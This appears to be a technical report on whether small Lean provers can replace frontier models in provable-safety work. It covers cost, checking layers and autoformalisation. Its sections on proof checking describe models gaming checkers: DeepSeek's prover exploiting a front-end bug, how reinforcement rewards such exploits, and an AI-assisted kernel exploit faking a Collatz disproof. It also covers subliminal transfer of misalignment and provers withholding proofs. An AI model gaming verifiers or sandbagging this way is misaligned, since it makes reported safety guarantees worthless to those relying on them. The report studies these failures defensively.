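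If repeated corrections don't produce a proof, Gemini writes a plan in ordinary language and turns it into a sketch. Delta Prover extracts the subgoals and tries to prove each one with the same correction loop. If any remain unproved, Gemini receives a list of them and writes a new sketch. Zhou and colleagues found that this method makes better use of extra computing than sampling many independent proofs.

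### Swapping the planner or the prover

Changing one part of such a system is the most direct way to find out which part a weaker model can replace. Here are the available comparisons, with BFS-Prover-V2 from the earlier section on training included:

| System | Planner | Who fills the gaps | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | none | itself | 90.4% | 86 of 644 |
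| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | none | itself | 86.1% | |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | itself | 95.1% | |
| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro | specialised prover | 99.2% | 462 of 660 |
| Hilbert | GPT-OSS-120B | specialised prover | | 88 of 660 |
| Delta Prover | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9% | |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | none | itself | | 359 of 660 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | ByteDance models | specialised prover | | 580 of 660 |

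According to Wizwand, Hilbert solved 462 PutnamBench problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as its planner, but only 88 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 by itself. If both Hilbert runs used the same prover and a similar budget, nearly all of Hilbert's advantage came from having a frontier model as the planner. Its best score depended on a closed model, even if its code and prover are open.

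GPT-OSS-120B is fairly good at mathematics. It found the answers to all 197 miniF2F problems that ask for one (see the previous section). But breaking a Putnam proof into Lean statements that are true, sufficient for the proof, and easy enough for a prover to prove is presumably much harder than answering a contest question.

Replacing the specialised prover seems to matter less, at least on miniF2F. Delta Prover solves 95.9% of the problems, eight fewer than Hilbert (99.2%) and slightly more than BFS-Prover-V2 with a Gemini planner. But each system has its own search tools and budget, and miniF2F leaves little room for differences at the top. A proper test would run Hilbert twice on PutnamBench, once with its usual prover and once with Gemini in the prover's place.

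The prover in Seed-Prover solved 359 problems without a separate planner, four times as many as Hilbert did with GPT-OSS-120B. A strong enough prover can evidently do much of its own planning. The full system solved 221 more problems, but it also had a far larger budget, so planning may account for only part of the increase.

The swaps suggest that in 2025 a small prover could replace a frontier model for the detailed Lean work but not for the planning. By late 2026, general models could do the detailed work too. Humanfia's system still splits theorems into parts, much as Hilbert does, but its recent entries credit only Claude and GPT models.

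### Cost per solved problem

Even if frontier models can do everything, a small prover might be worth using because it is cheaper. Developers report budgets for PutnamBench in several different units:

| System | Solved | Reported budget or cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 56.1% | about 500 TPU-days per problem |
| Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 1,840 attempts per problem on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 10 H20-days per problem |
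| Aleph Prover, December 2025 | 637 of 672 | about $54 per solved problem |
| Aleph Prover, January 2026 | 668 of 672 | about $68 per solved problem |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | 672 of 672 | $73.98 per solved problem |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 of 672 | about $4 per problem |

A TPU-day is one day's use of one of Google's AI chips, and an H20-day is one day's use of one Nvidia H20. Chen and colleagues give the budgets for AlphaProof and Seed-Prover. Mistral AI puts Seed-Prover's at $300 or more per problem, which works out to about $1.25 per chip-hour.

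Leanstral's $4 includes failures, so each solved problem cost about $4.60. This is still far less than the others, but a system's average is lower if it leaves the hardest problems unsolved. Aleph Prover's reports for December and January imply total spending of roughly $34,000 and $45,000, so the 31 problems it added between the two reports cost around $350 each. In the August results, its proofs cost between nine cents and $1,468.74.

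ProofBench allows a fairer comparison, because every system attempts the same 100 problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Aleph Prover both solved all of them, at average costs of $0.56 and $9.35 per problem. One algebraic geometry problem cost $113 with Aleph, about twice the cost of Sonnet's entire run. GPT-6 Luna cost only about six cents per problem solved, but it solved only 64. These figures are based on what providers charge, which may not reflect what the computing costs. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't publish the sizes of these models, so a low price doesn't show that a model is small.

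The small provers have no such list price, but their cost can be roughly estimated from that of Qwen 3.8 27B, which is close in size to Goedel's larger model. Qwen cost $2.30 per ProofBench problem for 3.75 million tokens, or about 61 cents per million. At that rate, the 12 million tokens that Goedel-Prover-V2 used on each PutnamBench problem would cost about $7.40. It solved fewer than one problem in seven, so each success would cost roughly $55, though someone with idle chips could do it for less. The $55 is about the same as Aleph's average in December 2025, when Aleph solved more than seven times as many problems. It is about twelve times Leanstral's average.

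A small prover needs far fewer attempts on easy theorems than on hard ones, so each proof costs less. But general models can also prove easy theorems cheaply. Klingner and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super produced correct proofs for less than a cent each.

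## Can a proof from an untrusted small prover be relied on?

The case for using weaker models in provable safety depends on a valid proof being equally good whoever wrote it. This is true of the proof term that Lean's kernel checks. But a prover outputs text, which several programs process before the theorem counts as proved. In 2025 these programs accepted invalid proofs from one of DeepSeek's provers, and the kernel never checked them. In 2026 the kernel itself accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture.

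### From a model's text to a verified theorem

Lean's front end reads the text, runs the tactics, builds the proof term and prints any errors. The kernel checks the term, and Lean then adds the theorem to its environment, the record of everything established so far. A user who distrusts the prover can add three more checks:

| Layer | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Turns text into a proof term and reports errors | A bug hides an error |
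| Kernel | Checks the proof term | The kernel has a bug |
| Axiom check | Lists the unproved assumptions behind the theorem | The list is incomplete |
| Independent recheck | Runs the exported proof through another kernel | Both kernels accept the same bad proof |
| Statement comparison | Compares the theorem with a trusted copy | The trusted copy has the wrong meaning |

Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms, so the axiom check looks for any others. A common one comes from `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by compiling and running a program. It adds an axiom that the compiled program's answer is right, so anyone relying on the proof must trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that compiler bugs have already led to proofs of false statements, and they recommend that benchmarks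 ban or restrict the tactic.

Comparing statements is necessary because a prover may be able to change what a theorem means. In a forum thread about Ren and colleagues' prover, a Lean user redefined `Real.sqrt` to return its input unchanged, then proved that 2 is its own square root. The kernel correctly accepted the proof because the theorem now meant only that 2 = 2. SafeVerify, a tool from the Lean community, rejected the file because the theorem no longer matched a trusted copy of the statement. Any prover that can write its own definitions above the theorem could do the same as the user did.

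Lean's Comparator is now the recommended way to check proofs that might be deceptive. It exports the proof from Lean before checking it, and can also check it with nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

### The proofs that the kernel never saw

Ren and colleagues included 13 PutnamBench problems that only their 7B model had solved in a combined total of 62, and attributed those 13 solutions to the model's newly discovered skill with library facts about finite sets. The day after the release, a Lean user who had tried the 7B model pointed out that the two example proofs in the appendix established almost nothing. Both relied on a tactic that searches the library for a useful fact, and the search had found none.

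When the search fails, this tactic leaves a `sorry`, and Lean normally prints a warning. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, an unresolved detail in the proof's types could suppress the warning. In that case Lean also didn't add the theorem to its environment, so the kernel never checked it. The library facts about finite sets happened to introduce that detail, so the proofs that seemed to show skill also triggered the bug. DeepSeek seems to have checked proofs by looking for errors and warnings, and these proofs produced neither.

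Rute went through the checks that DeepSeek could have run. Building the whole file would not have exposed the bad proofs, and neither would running lean4checker alone, because lean4checker rechecks the theorems that Lean has recorded, and these were missing from the record. Checking the theorem's axioms in Lean would have worked, but only because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Requiring evidence that Lean has recorded the theorem is therefore safer than relying on the absence of an error. Kimina's developers tried one of the two proofs on Numina's own checking server, which flagged it as incomplete.

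While investigating, Lean users found another bug, in Lean 4.19, that could make the axiom command miss a `sorry`. Lean still printed an error in that case, so a user who also checked for errors would have noticed. Having two bugs may explain why sources disagree about which version fixed the problem. Tests on the forum found DeepSeek's bug only in versions up to 4.12, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues put the fix at 4.20.

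The effect on the 671B model's results was small. Users found three invalid proofs, one of a miniF2F validation problem and two of PutnamBench problems by the 7B model. One user ran all 439 released miniF2F proofs through SafeVerify, and only the known invalid one failed. Another needed about 18 gigabytes of memory and passed on a larger machine. The 88.9% score on the miniF2F test set is therefore still valid.

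Doubts about the PutnamBench proofs took longer to resolve. In May 2025, InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, on suggestions that the proofs were "nonsense". George Tsoukalas then checked the 49 proofs DeepSeek had submitted and reported in June that all of them passed. Two of the formal statements had mistakes that made them much easier than the original problems, so he lowered the total to 47. DeepSeek's revised paper acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, so the combined total of 62, which includes that model's extra solutions, is no longer reliable.

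Rechecking also has to use the right version of Lean. When one user tried the miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.19, 73 of them failed, mostly because theorems in the library had new names. Those failures don't make the original proofs invalid.

### Why training finds such gaps

Reinforcement learning makes accepted proofs more likely, including those that Lean accepts by mistake. The rescaling step in GRPO gives rare successes an especially large push. If the checker accepts a share p of the attempts at a theorem, each accepted attempt gets a rescaled reward of

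$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

Training gives each successful attempt a weight of 1 when 16 of 32 attempts succeed, and about 5.6 when only one does. So if a theorem is too hard for the model and a single attempt passes because of a bug, training reinforces that attempt more than five times as strongly as an ordinary proof of a theorem the model solves half the time. The model can therefore learn to exploit the bug after hitting on it by chance just once or twice, without any intent to cheat.

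Expert iteration has the same weakness. DeepSeek's version focused on unsolved problems, for which a false proof may be the only one the checker accepts. The invalid miniF2F proof probably came from this stage. One forum user attributed it to the 671B model, but Ren and colleagues' original results list the problem among those solved during the curriculum, when a 7B model was filling gaps in proofs. If the proof did come from this stage, it was probably in the training data for both released models.

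Huajian Xin, the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 paper's lead author, said on the forum that the earlier prover had also relied on Lean's warnings, but that he had not seen it use the search tactic in any proof. Evidently, a later model can regularly use a gap in the checking that an earlier one did not use.

Sampling many proofs raises the chance that at least one is false but passes the check. A model that writes such a proof once in 1,000 attempts has about a 64% chance of producing at least one in 1,024. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available check during training as well as afterwards. This takes more compute, but if the strict check came only at the end, the model would already have learned to write bad proofs.

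### The ProofGate audit

*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, presented at ICML in 2026, is the largest audit of these provers' published proofs, and its results are more reassuring. It checked 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. All passed the kernel-level check, and none contained a `sorry`.

Eleven of Kimina's 197 proofs used `native_decide`, which requires trusting Lean's compiler. A stricter rule that excludes those proofs leaves 186 and lowers Kimina's score on the 244 test problems from 80.7% to 76.2%. All of DeepSeek's proofs passed under the stricter rule.

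DeepSeek originally released 439 proofs. The missing one is presumably the invalid proof, which DeepSeek withdrew when it revised the paper. The perfect result shows that the current collection is sound, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek's original checking was good enough. The audit also covers only miniF2F, and two of the three known bad proofs were for PutnamBench.

Yang and colleagues couldn't audit Goedel-Prover-V2 because what its makers had released as miniF2F proofs were the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Anyone with enough computing power can still download the model, generate new proofs and check those, but this would not verify the proofs behind the published score.

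The audit also estimated how often the formal statements differ in meaning from the original problems, using a language model that measures text similarity. It flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items from the test set, which is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that human experts found in earlier work. The similar rates don't show that the two methods would flag the same statements, and text similarity seems a crude way to detect a missing condition.

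### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI help, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated copy of nanoda accepted it.

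The proof was invalid. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel did not fully check certain parameters in nested inductive types, a way of defining one type of data inside another. With a definition written to exploit this gap, anything could be proved, including a contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day. De Moura says the bug was a programming mistake in the kernel, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

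The front end would have caught this error, so the proof bypassed the front end using metaprogramming, code that builds Lean definitions and can send them straight to the kernel. In DeepSeek's case, the front end had failed, and the kernel would have rejected the proofs if it had received them.

nanoda did not have the same bug. It had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file was built to exploit both. He believed the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design.

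A second checker gives limited protection against an author who searches for bugs. If two kernels each accept one in a million random bad proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated, about one in a trillion would get past both. That figure greatly overstates the protection when the author can design a proof to fool both kernels. A separately written second kernel still makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs two different bugs instead of one.

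Comparator would not have stopped the Collatz proof without an up-to-date external checker. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026) confirm that the bug was exploitable even through Comparator. Less than a week earlier, the notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) had described a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect Comparator, because the attacking code had to run in the same process as the kernel.

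More such bugs are likely. An Openwall security notice (2026) quotes de Moura's reaction: "This is going to keep happening." He thinks AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

A simple precaution for a small prover is to allow only ordinary tactics and reject any output that contains metaprogramming, without which the July bug was unreachable. A sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine, is also sensible because Lean code can run operating-system commands. Relying on the prover being too weak to exploit a bug would be risky. A stronger model is probably better at finding kernel bugs, but DeepSeek's 7B prover repeatedly exploited the front-end bug, while Ren and colleagues saw no sign of that pattern in the 671B model.

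### Can a student inherit hidden traits?

A small prover might also pick up unwanted tendencies from its teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this can happen through data that looks harmless. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

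In another experiment, closer to Lean training, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The teacher wrote reasoning for school mathematics problems. They kept only examples with correct answers and removed any that looked misaligned, but students trained on the rest still picked up some of the misalignment. Keeping only the proofs that Lean accepts is a similar filter, and there is no obvious reason it would remove a hidden signal.

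The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters, or very similar ones. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. One training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

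$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\mathsf T} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So to a first approximation, training never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. This doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up any particular trait. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the effect is fragile and that rewording the prompts usually suppresses it.

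Some of the provers share a starting point with a teacher, as the 671B DeepSeek prover does with DeepSeek-V3 and the 32B Pythagoras-Prover does with the 32B Goedel-Prover-V2. The 7B DeepSeek prover had a different base from its 671B teacher, so transfer that depends on a shared base is less likely there. But ordinary imitation doesn't require a shared base, and a student can learn a bad proof technique from any teacher whose examples contain it.

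If the checker is sound and someone other than the prover has set the statement, a hidden trait can't make a false theorem pass. It could still affect which theorems the prover proves, and the checker can't show whether a proof is missing because the theorem was too hard or because the prover held back. This is mostly a nuisance when the user needs a proof before going ahead. It is more serious if the user asks the prover to look for mistakes, as Numina did when it used a prover to filter out false problems, because a failure to find a mistake is then treated as evidence that the statement is true.

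The checker gives no such protection when the untrusted model also writes the statement. Suppose a program must never send a customer's password to another company, but the model's formal version of this requirement covers only unencrypted passwords. Lean could accept a valid proof of this weaker claim. Comparing the theorem with a reference copy would reveal the difference only if a trustworthy person or system had written the copy.

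Models can mistranslate a problem into Lean by accident. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tested a 7B autoformaliser on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its translations led to proofs for only 28% of the problems, and a manual audit found that only about 43% of those proofs were faithful to the original problem. That implies a faithful proof for about 12% of the problems.

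## What would safety proofs demand that contest problems do not?

The case for using small provers in safety work assumes that safety proofs resemble the proofs those provers have already produced. On miniF2F or PutnamBench, a prover receives a finished statement that is usually true and mostly concerns objects that Mathlib already covers. In safety work, somebody first has to write the world model and the safety specification, often with definitions that no library contains. The statement may also be false, because the system may be unsafe.

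### A tank that must not overflow

Here is a small made-up example. A tank holds 100 litres, and up to 3 litres flow in each minute. A controller opens a drain, which removes 5 litres a minute, when the level is above 90. The sensor is slow, so the controller always sees the level from one minute earlier. The task is to prove that the tank never overflows:

```
def drain (reading : ℤ) : ℤ := if reading > 90 then 5 else 0

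theorem tank_safe (level inflow : ℕ → ℤ)
    (start : level 0 = 50 ∧ level 1 = 50)
    (supply : ∀ t, inflow t ≤ 3)
    (flow : ∀ t, level (t + 2) =
      level (t + 1) + inflow (t + 1) - drain (level t)) :
    ∀ t, level t ≤ 100 := by
  have key : ∀ t, level (t + 1) ≤ level t + 3 ∧ level (t + 1) ≤ 96 := by
    sorry
  sorry
```

The definition of `drain` and the three assumptions are the world model. The safety specification is the claim that `level t ≤ 100` at every minute t.

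The obvious proof by induction fails, because knowing only that the level is at most 100 now does not guarantee that it will be at most 100 a minute later. If the level were 100 now and had been 90 a minute ago, the drain would stay shut and the level could reach 103. The tank never gets into that situation, but the proof has to show why. The claim `key` does this by adding that the level rises by at most 3 litres a minute and never exceeds 96.

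Suppose `key` holds now. If the controller's reading is at most 90, the current level is at most 93, so the next level is at most 96. If the reading is above 90, the drain is open, and the next level is at most 96 + 3 − 5 = 94. Either way, `key` still holds a minute later. A claim that stays true from step to step is called an invariant, and finding it is the only part of the proof that requires insight.

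Judging by their results on contest problems, small provers could probably do some of the work but not all of it:

| Step | Could a small prover do it? |
|---|---|
| Decide that overflow is the danger and 100 litres the limit | No |
| Find out the inflow, the drain rate and the delay | No, this takes measurements |
| Write the model and the specification in Lean | Not reliably |
| Find the invariant | Probably here, less often in a large system |
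| Prove the invariant by induction | Yes |
| Derive the 100-litre limit from it | Yes |
| Explain why a proof attempt failed | Only in part |

The last row matters more in safety work than in a contest. Suppose the drain removes only 2 litres a minute. If 3 litres flow in every minute, the level passes 100 at minute 22, so the theorem is false. A prover might show this by proving the negation, and Goedel-Prover-V2 was at least trained on negated statements. But if the prover proves neither the theorem nor its negation, the user can't tell whether the tank is unsafe or the prover is too weak to prove it safe.

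A stronger prover makes failure more informative. Suppose that one design in ten is unsafe and that a prover finds proofs for 60% of the safe ones. After a failed attempt, the chance that the design is unsafe is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4} \approx 22\%.$$

With a prover that handles 99% of the safe designs, the figure is about 92%.

### How well do models write formal statements?

The autoformalisers that supplied the provers' training problems give some idea of how hard the third row of the table is. Numina's Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B started from a Qwen coding model. On a test set of about 1,000 problems, Lean accepted 90% of its statements as well formed. *Kimina-Prover Preview* reports that only 66% also satisfied a language model that judged their meaning. The true accuracy may have been lower, because the team's Lean experts saw the autoformaliser repeat mistakes that the judge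 could not catch.

The team also found that training on statements from Mathlib made the autoformaliser worse. One suggested reason is that those statements depend on definitions made elsewhere, which may confuse the model. That is discouraging for safety work, where most statements would depend on definitions written for the project.

Goedel-Formalizer-V2 passed 228 of 300 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, while Kimina's autoformaliser passed 161. Unlike Kimina's, it learned from Claude Sonnet 4's examples to reason before translating, and *Goedel-Prover-V2* attributes the higher score to this reasoning.

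These scores depend heavily on the test. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) also used 300 Omni-MATH problems, almost all of which ask for an answer. A translation passed only if the judge approved it four times out of four, and the autoformaliser didn't see a solution. Under these rules, Goedel-Formalizer-V2 scored 26.7% with one try, compared with 76% in its makers' test.

Part of the difficulty is that Lean needs a claim to prove, and "find the largest n" isn't one. Hirtz and colleagues report that when a model translated such questions in a single step, it guessed an answer and wrote it into the theorem in 70.9% of cases. Their system, Sage, splits the work into four steps and revises each draft using Lean's error messages and a critique of the draft's meaning. Sage cut the guessing rate to 2.7% and scored 50.3% with one try and 73.3% with four.

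The one-try score is the more useful of the two. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not which of four candidate statements is faithful, so the user has to read all four or rely on another model to choose.

The most informative comparison covers 227 statements from university textbooks. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, accepted a translation if Lean compiled it and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness:

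| System | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover | 4.6–6.2% |
| Three specialised autoformalisers, including Kimina's | 10.1–13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one try | 19.8–27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting model and Lean's feedback | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one try | 83.3% each |

GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two models. The provers did worst, partly because they often wrote proofs or malformed code when the prompt asked only for a statement. Learning to prove contest theorems evidently didn't teach them to state new ones.

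Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of GPT-5.2's statements that compiled by an average of 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were statements that the judges rejected. A model can respond to an error message by changing the statement until Lean accepts it, even if that alters the meaning.

The two newest models may be better than 83.3% suggests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol later reviewed the 54 rejected translations from those models and found real errors in only 4. Most of the others were faithful translations that GPT-5.2 had misjudged. The review didn't cover the accepted translations, though, and Claude was partly reviewing its own work. The two newest models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

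For safety, the important number is how many wrong statements get through. Let e be the share of compiled statements that are wrong, m the share of wrong statements that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. Among accepted statements, the share that are wrong is

$$\frac{e\,m}{e\,m + (1 - e)(1 - f)}.$$

With m and f both at 10%, about 45 of every 1,000 accepted statements are wrong if the autoformaliser makes mistakes 30% of the time, and about one is wrong if it makes mistakes 1% of the time. Even a single wrong statement can undermine a safety case, and people would still have to find it.

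### Why Lean can't check the meaning

Small changes to a statement can alter its meaning completely. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A version that omits the condition that the set is non-empty is false. Another version swaps two phrases and so means only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y, which is trivially true because x can be y. Lean accepts all three versions as well formed. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading autoformaliser's statements had changed the meaning in some way.

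The same slip would ruin the tank theorem. Suppose the specification became

```
∀ t, ∃ s, level s ≤ 100
```

This statement means that for every minute t there is some minute s at which the level is at most 100. Choosing s = 0 always satisfies it, so any prover could prove it at once, even for the tank with the weak drain.

Other errors come from a library's conventions. One statement in Zhang and colleagues' test is that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The GPT-5.2 agent's translation looks right but is false, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and so did one of three human reviewers.

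A better checker wouldn't solve the problem, because the author's intention isn't in the Lean file. Suppose two engineers both write `level t ≤ 100`, but one means the level at each whole minute and the other means the level at every instant. Lean checks the same text in both cases and must return the same verdict, although the text is right for only one of them. Adding a description in ordinary language doesn't solve this, because a person or another program has to interpret it. Comparing the theorem with a trusted copy helps only if the copy correctly states what the author meant.

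Partial checks are still worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same theorems and tried to prove in Lean that the two versions were equivalent, succeeding with 113. Lean's own search tactic proved 105 of these, and an open 20-billion-parameter model proved the other eight. Two translations can share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove they are faithful, but disagreement is a reason to look more closely. A small prover would suit this job. It could also check that a theorem's assumptions don't contradict each other, or that simple consequences follow as expected.

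Models can also help check whether a translation preserves the original meaning. *CriticLean* (2025) describes models trained to spot errors such as missing conditions and misplaced quantifiers. On its test of 250 correct and 250 incorrect translations, QwQ-32B, the general model that Numina had used as a judge, scored above 80. That is useful for filtering training data but too low for approving a safety specification.

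### Proofs about programs

A program already has an exact meaning, so verifying one avoids much of the modelling, but the three provers still do poorly at it. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest version of each on 427 tasks about short programs, with 128 attempts per task, and none solved more than 23.8%. The paper attributes these scores to the new definitions in every program, the different tactics that these proofs need, and the lack of written explanations of how to prove programs correct. Its own 8B model, trained on examples from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, solved 62.0% of the tasks with a larger search budget. On 500 theorems from real verification projects, *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured 5.6% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 41.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, which could also repair its failed proofs. Frontier models have since done much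 better. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 theorems, half of them about real C code such as parts of Linux, and the best specialised prover solved about 2% on its first attempt. By October, an agent built on Anthropic's Fable 5 had proved or refuted 597 of them, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). On 2,000 new statements about Rust programs, the same agent proved 52.7% and left nearly all the rest undecided.

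Mistral AI tried the whole process, including writing the specifications, on 57 code repositories. A tool called Aeneas translated Rust code into Lean, and Leanstral 1.5 inferred from the code which properties it was meant to satisfy. Leanstral then tried four times to prove each property. If all four attempts failed, it tried four times to prove the negation. This flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, five of them previously unreported on GitHub. One was an overflow that occurred only for the largest 64-bit number, which ordinary testing could easily miss. In most of the other 36 cases, the code was presumably never meant to satisfy the inferred property.

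### Is provable safety feasible?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that world models and specifications are the bottleneck, so better provers won't bring it much closer. If proofs were a fifth of the total work, automating them completely would remove only that fifth. The tank theorem leaves out a blocked drain, a broken sensor and a person with a hose, and no proof can reveal that they are missing. A tank is also about as simple as a physical system gets, while an AI system that gives advice to people would need a model of how people respond to advice and a formal definition of harm that others would accept.

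Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as its errors are on the safe side. The tank's controller works for any inflow up to 5 litres a minute, so an engineer who isn't sure about the figure of 3 can prove the theorem for 5. A monitor could also shut off the supply if the inflow went above the assumed limit. The theorem would then depend on the monitor and the valve, which engineers can test, instead of on a forecast of the inflow. Neither approach covers a danger that nobody thought of.

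The supporters' case is strongest for software. Xu and colleagues call automatic proof a key bottleneck in program verification, where people have been writing specifications for decades. In one example, a linked-list library needed about 600 lines of annotations to pass an industrial verifier, nearly as many as the code itself. If AI can do most of that work, verification could become practical for much more software. In C-to-Rust translation, one of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples, the old program also supplies most of the specification.

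Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British government research funding agency ARIA, is funding work on the harder parts. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams in category theory, formal verification and sociotechnical integration. Category theory offers ways to build a large model out of smaller ones, and sociotechnical integration presumably covers how institutions would agree on specifications and use the resulting guarantees. This mix suggests that ARIA doesn't regard proof as the only obstacle.

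The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because they tend to have different systems in mind. A proof that a translated program behaves like the original, or that a controller keeps within its limits, looks achievable, and the statement is short enough for several experts to check. For a general-purpose AI system acting among people, the critics have the better argument at present. Recent progress in writing formal statements doesn't change that much, because Zhang and colleagues' models started from textbook sentences, most of which were already precise. A requirement such as "do not help anyone make a pathogen" must be made precise before anyone can formalize it, and that takes knowledge of biology and decisions about acceptable risk that a Lean prover doesn't provide.

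## If a frontier model was needed as the teacher, has it been replaced?

The argument for using small provers in safety work concludes that weaker models can take the place of frontier ones. That could mean any of three things:

- Nobody has to run a frontier model to write the proofs.
- Nobody has to use a frontier model's output to train the prover.
- Nobody ever had to build a frontier model, because the prover could have existed without one.

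The small provers clearly meet the lowest of these standards. Each can write proofs on a machine with no connection to any other model, unless the user adds a planner such as GPT-5. Their training histories are more mixed (DeepSeek-V3 counts here as a frontier model of its date):

| Prover | Frontier output in its own training data | Frontier output further back |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | DeepSeek-V3's subgoals, as practice problems | DeepSeek-V3's plans, through the 671B prover |
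| Kimina-Prover, 1.5B and 7B | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, through the 72B prover |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | None | DeepSeek-V3, through DeepSeek's provers; Claude Sonnet 4, through the autoformaliser |
| Pythagoras-Prover | None | The same two, through Goedel's models |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| NanoProof | None | None known |

Several of these provers were trained without using a frontier model directly, but every strong prover with a known history depended on one at least indirectly. NanoProof is the exception, but it proves only about half of miniF2F.

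### The case for replacement

A prover needs its teacher only during training and can then write proofs for years. Claude wrote about 20,000 reasoning traces for Kimina-Prover, but the finished prover would still work if the team lost access to Claude.

Whether this saves money depends on how many proofs the user needs. Let T be the cost of teaching, f the cost of a proof from a frontier model and s the cost of the same proof from the student. Teaching pays for itself after

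$$N = \frac{T}{f - s}$$

proofs. If teaching costs $20,000 and the two kinds of proof cost 6 cents and 2 cents, that is 500,000 proofs. A large verification project could need that many. But general models already prove easy theorems for less than a cent, and if f is no higher than s, teaching never pays for itself.

A local prover has advantages besides cost. A company can verify secret code without sending it to a provider, and a regulator can keep the exact model that produced a certificate. Outsiders can also examine the model's parameters, but nobody can tell from seven billion numbers how a prover will handle a new theorem, so in practice people would inspect it by testing it.

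Lean's check also means that the student's developers don't have to trust the teacher's proofs, since a false proof won't get into the training set. But Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem. Goedel's autoformaliser was trained on Claude's translations, and if it learned to mistranslate some kind of problem, Lean would accept proofs of the mistranslated versions.

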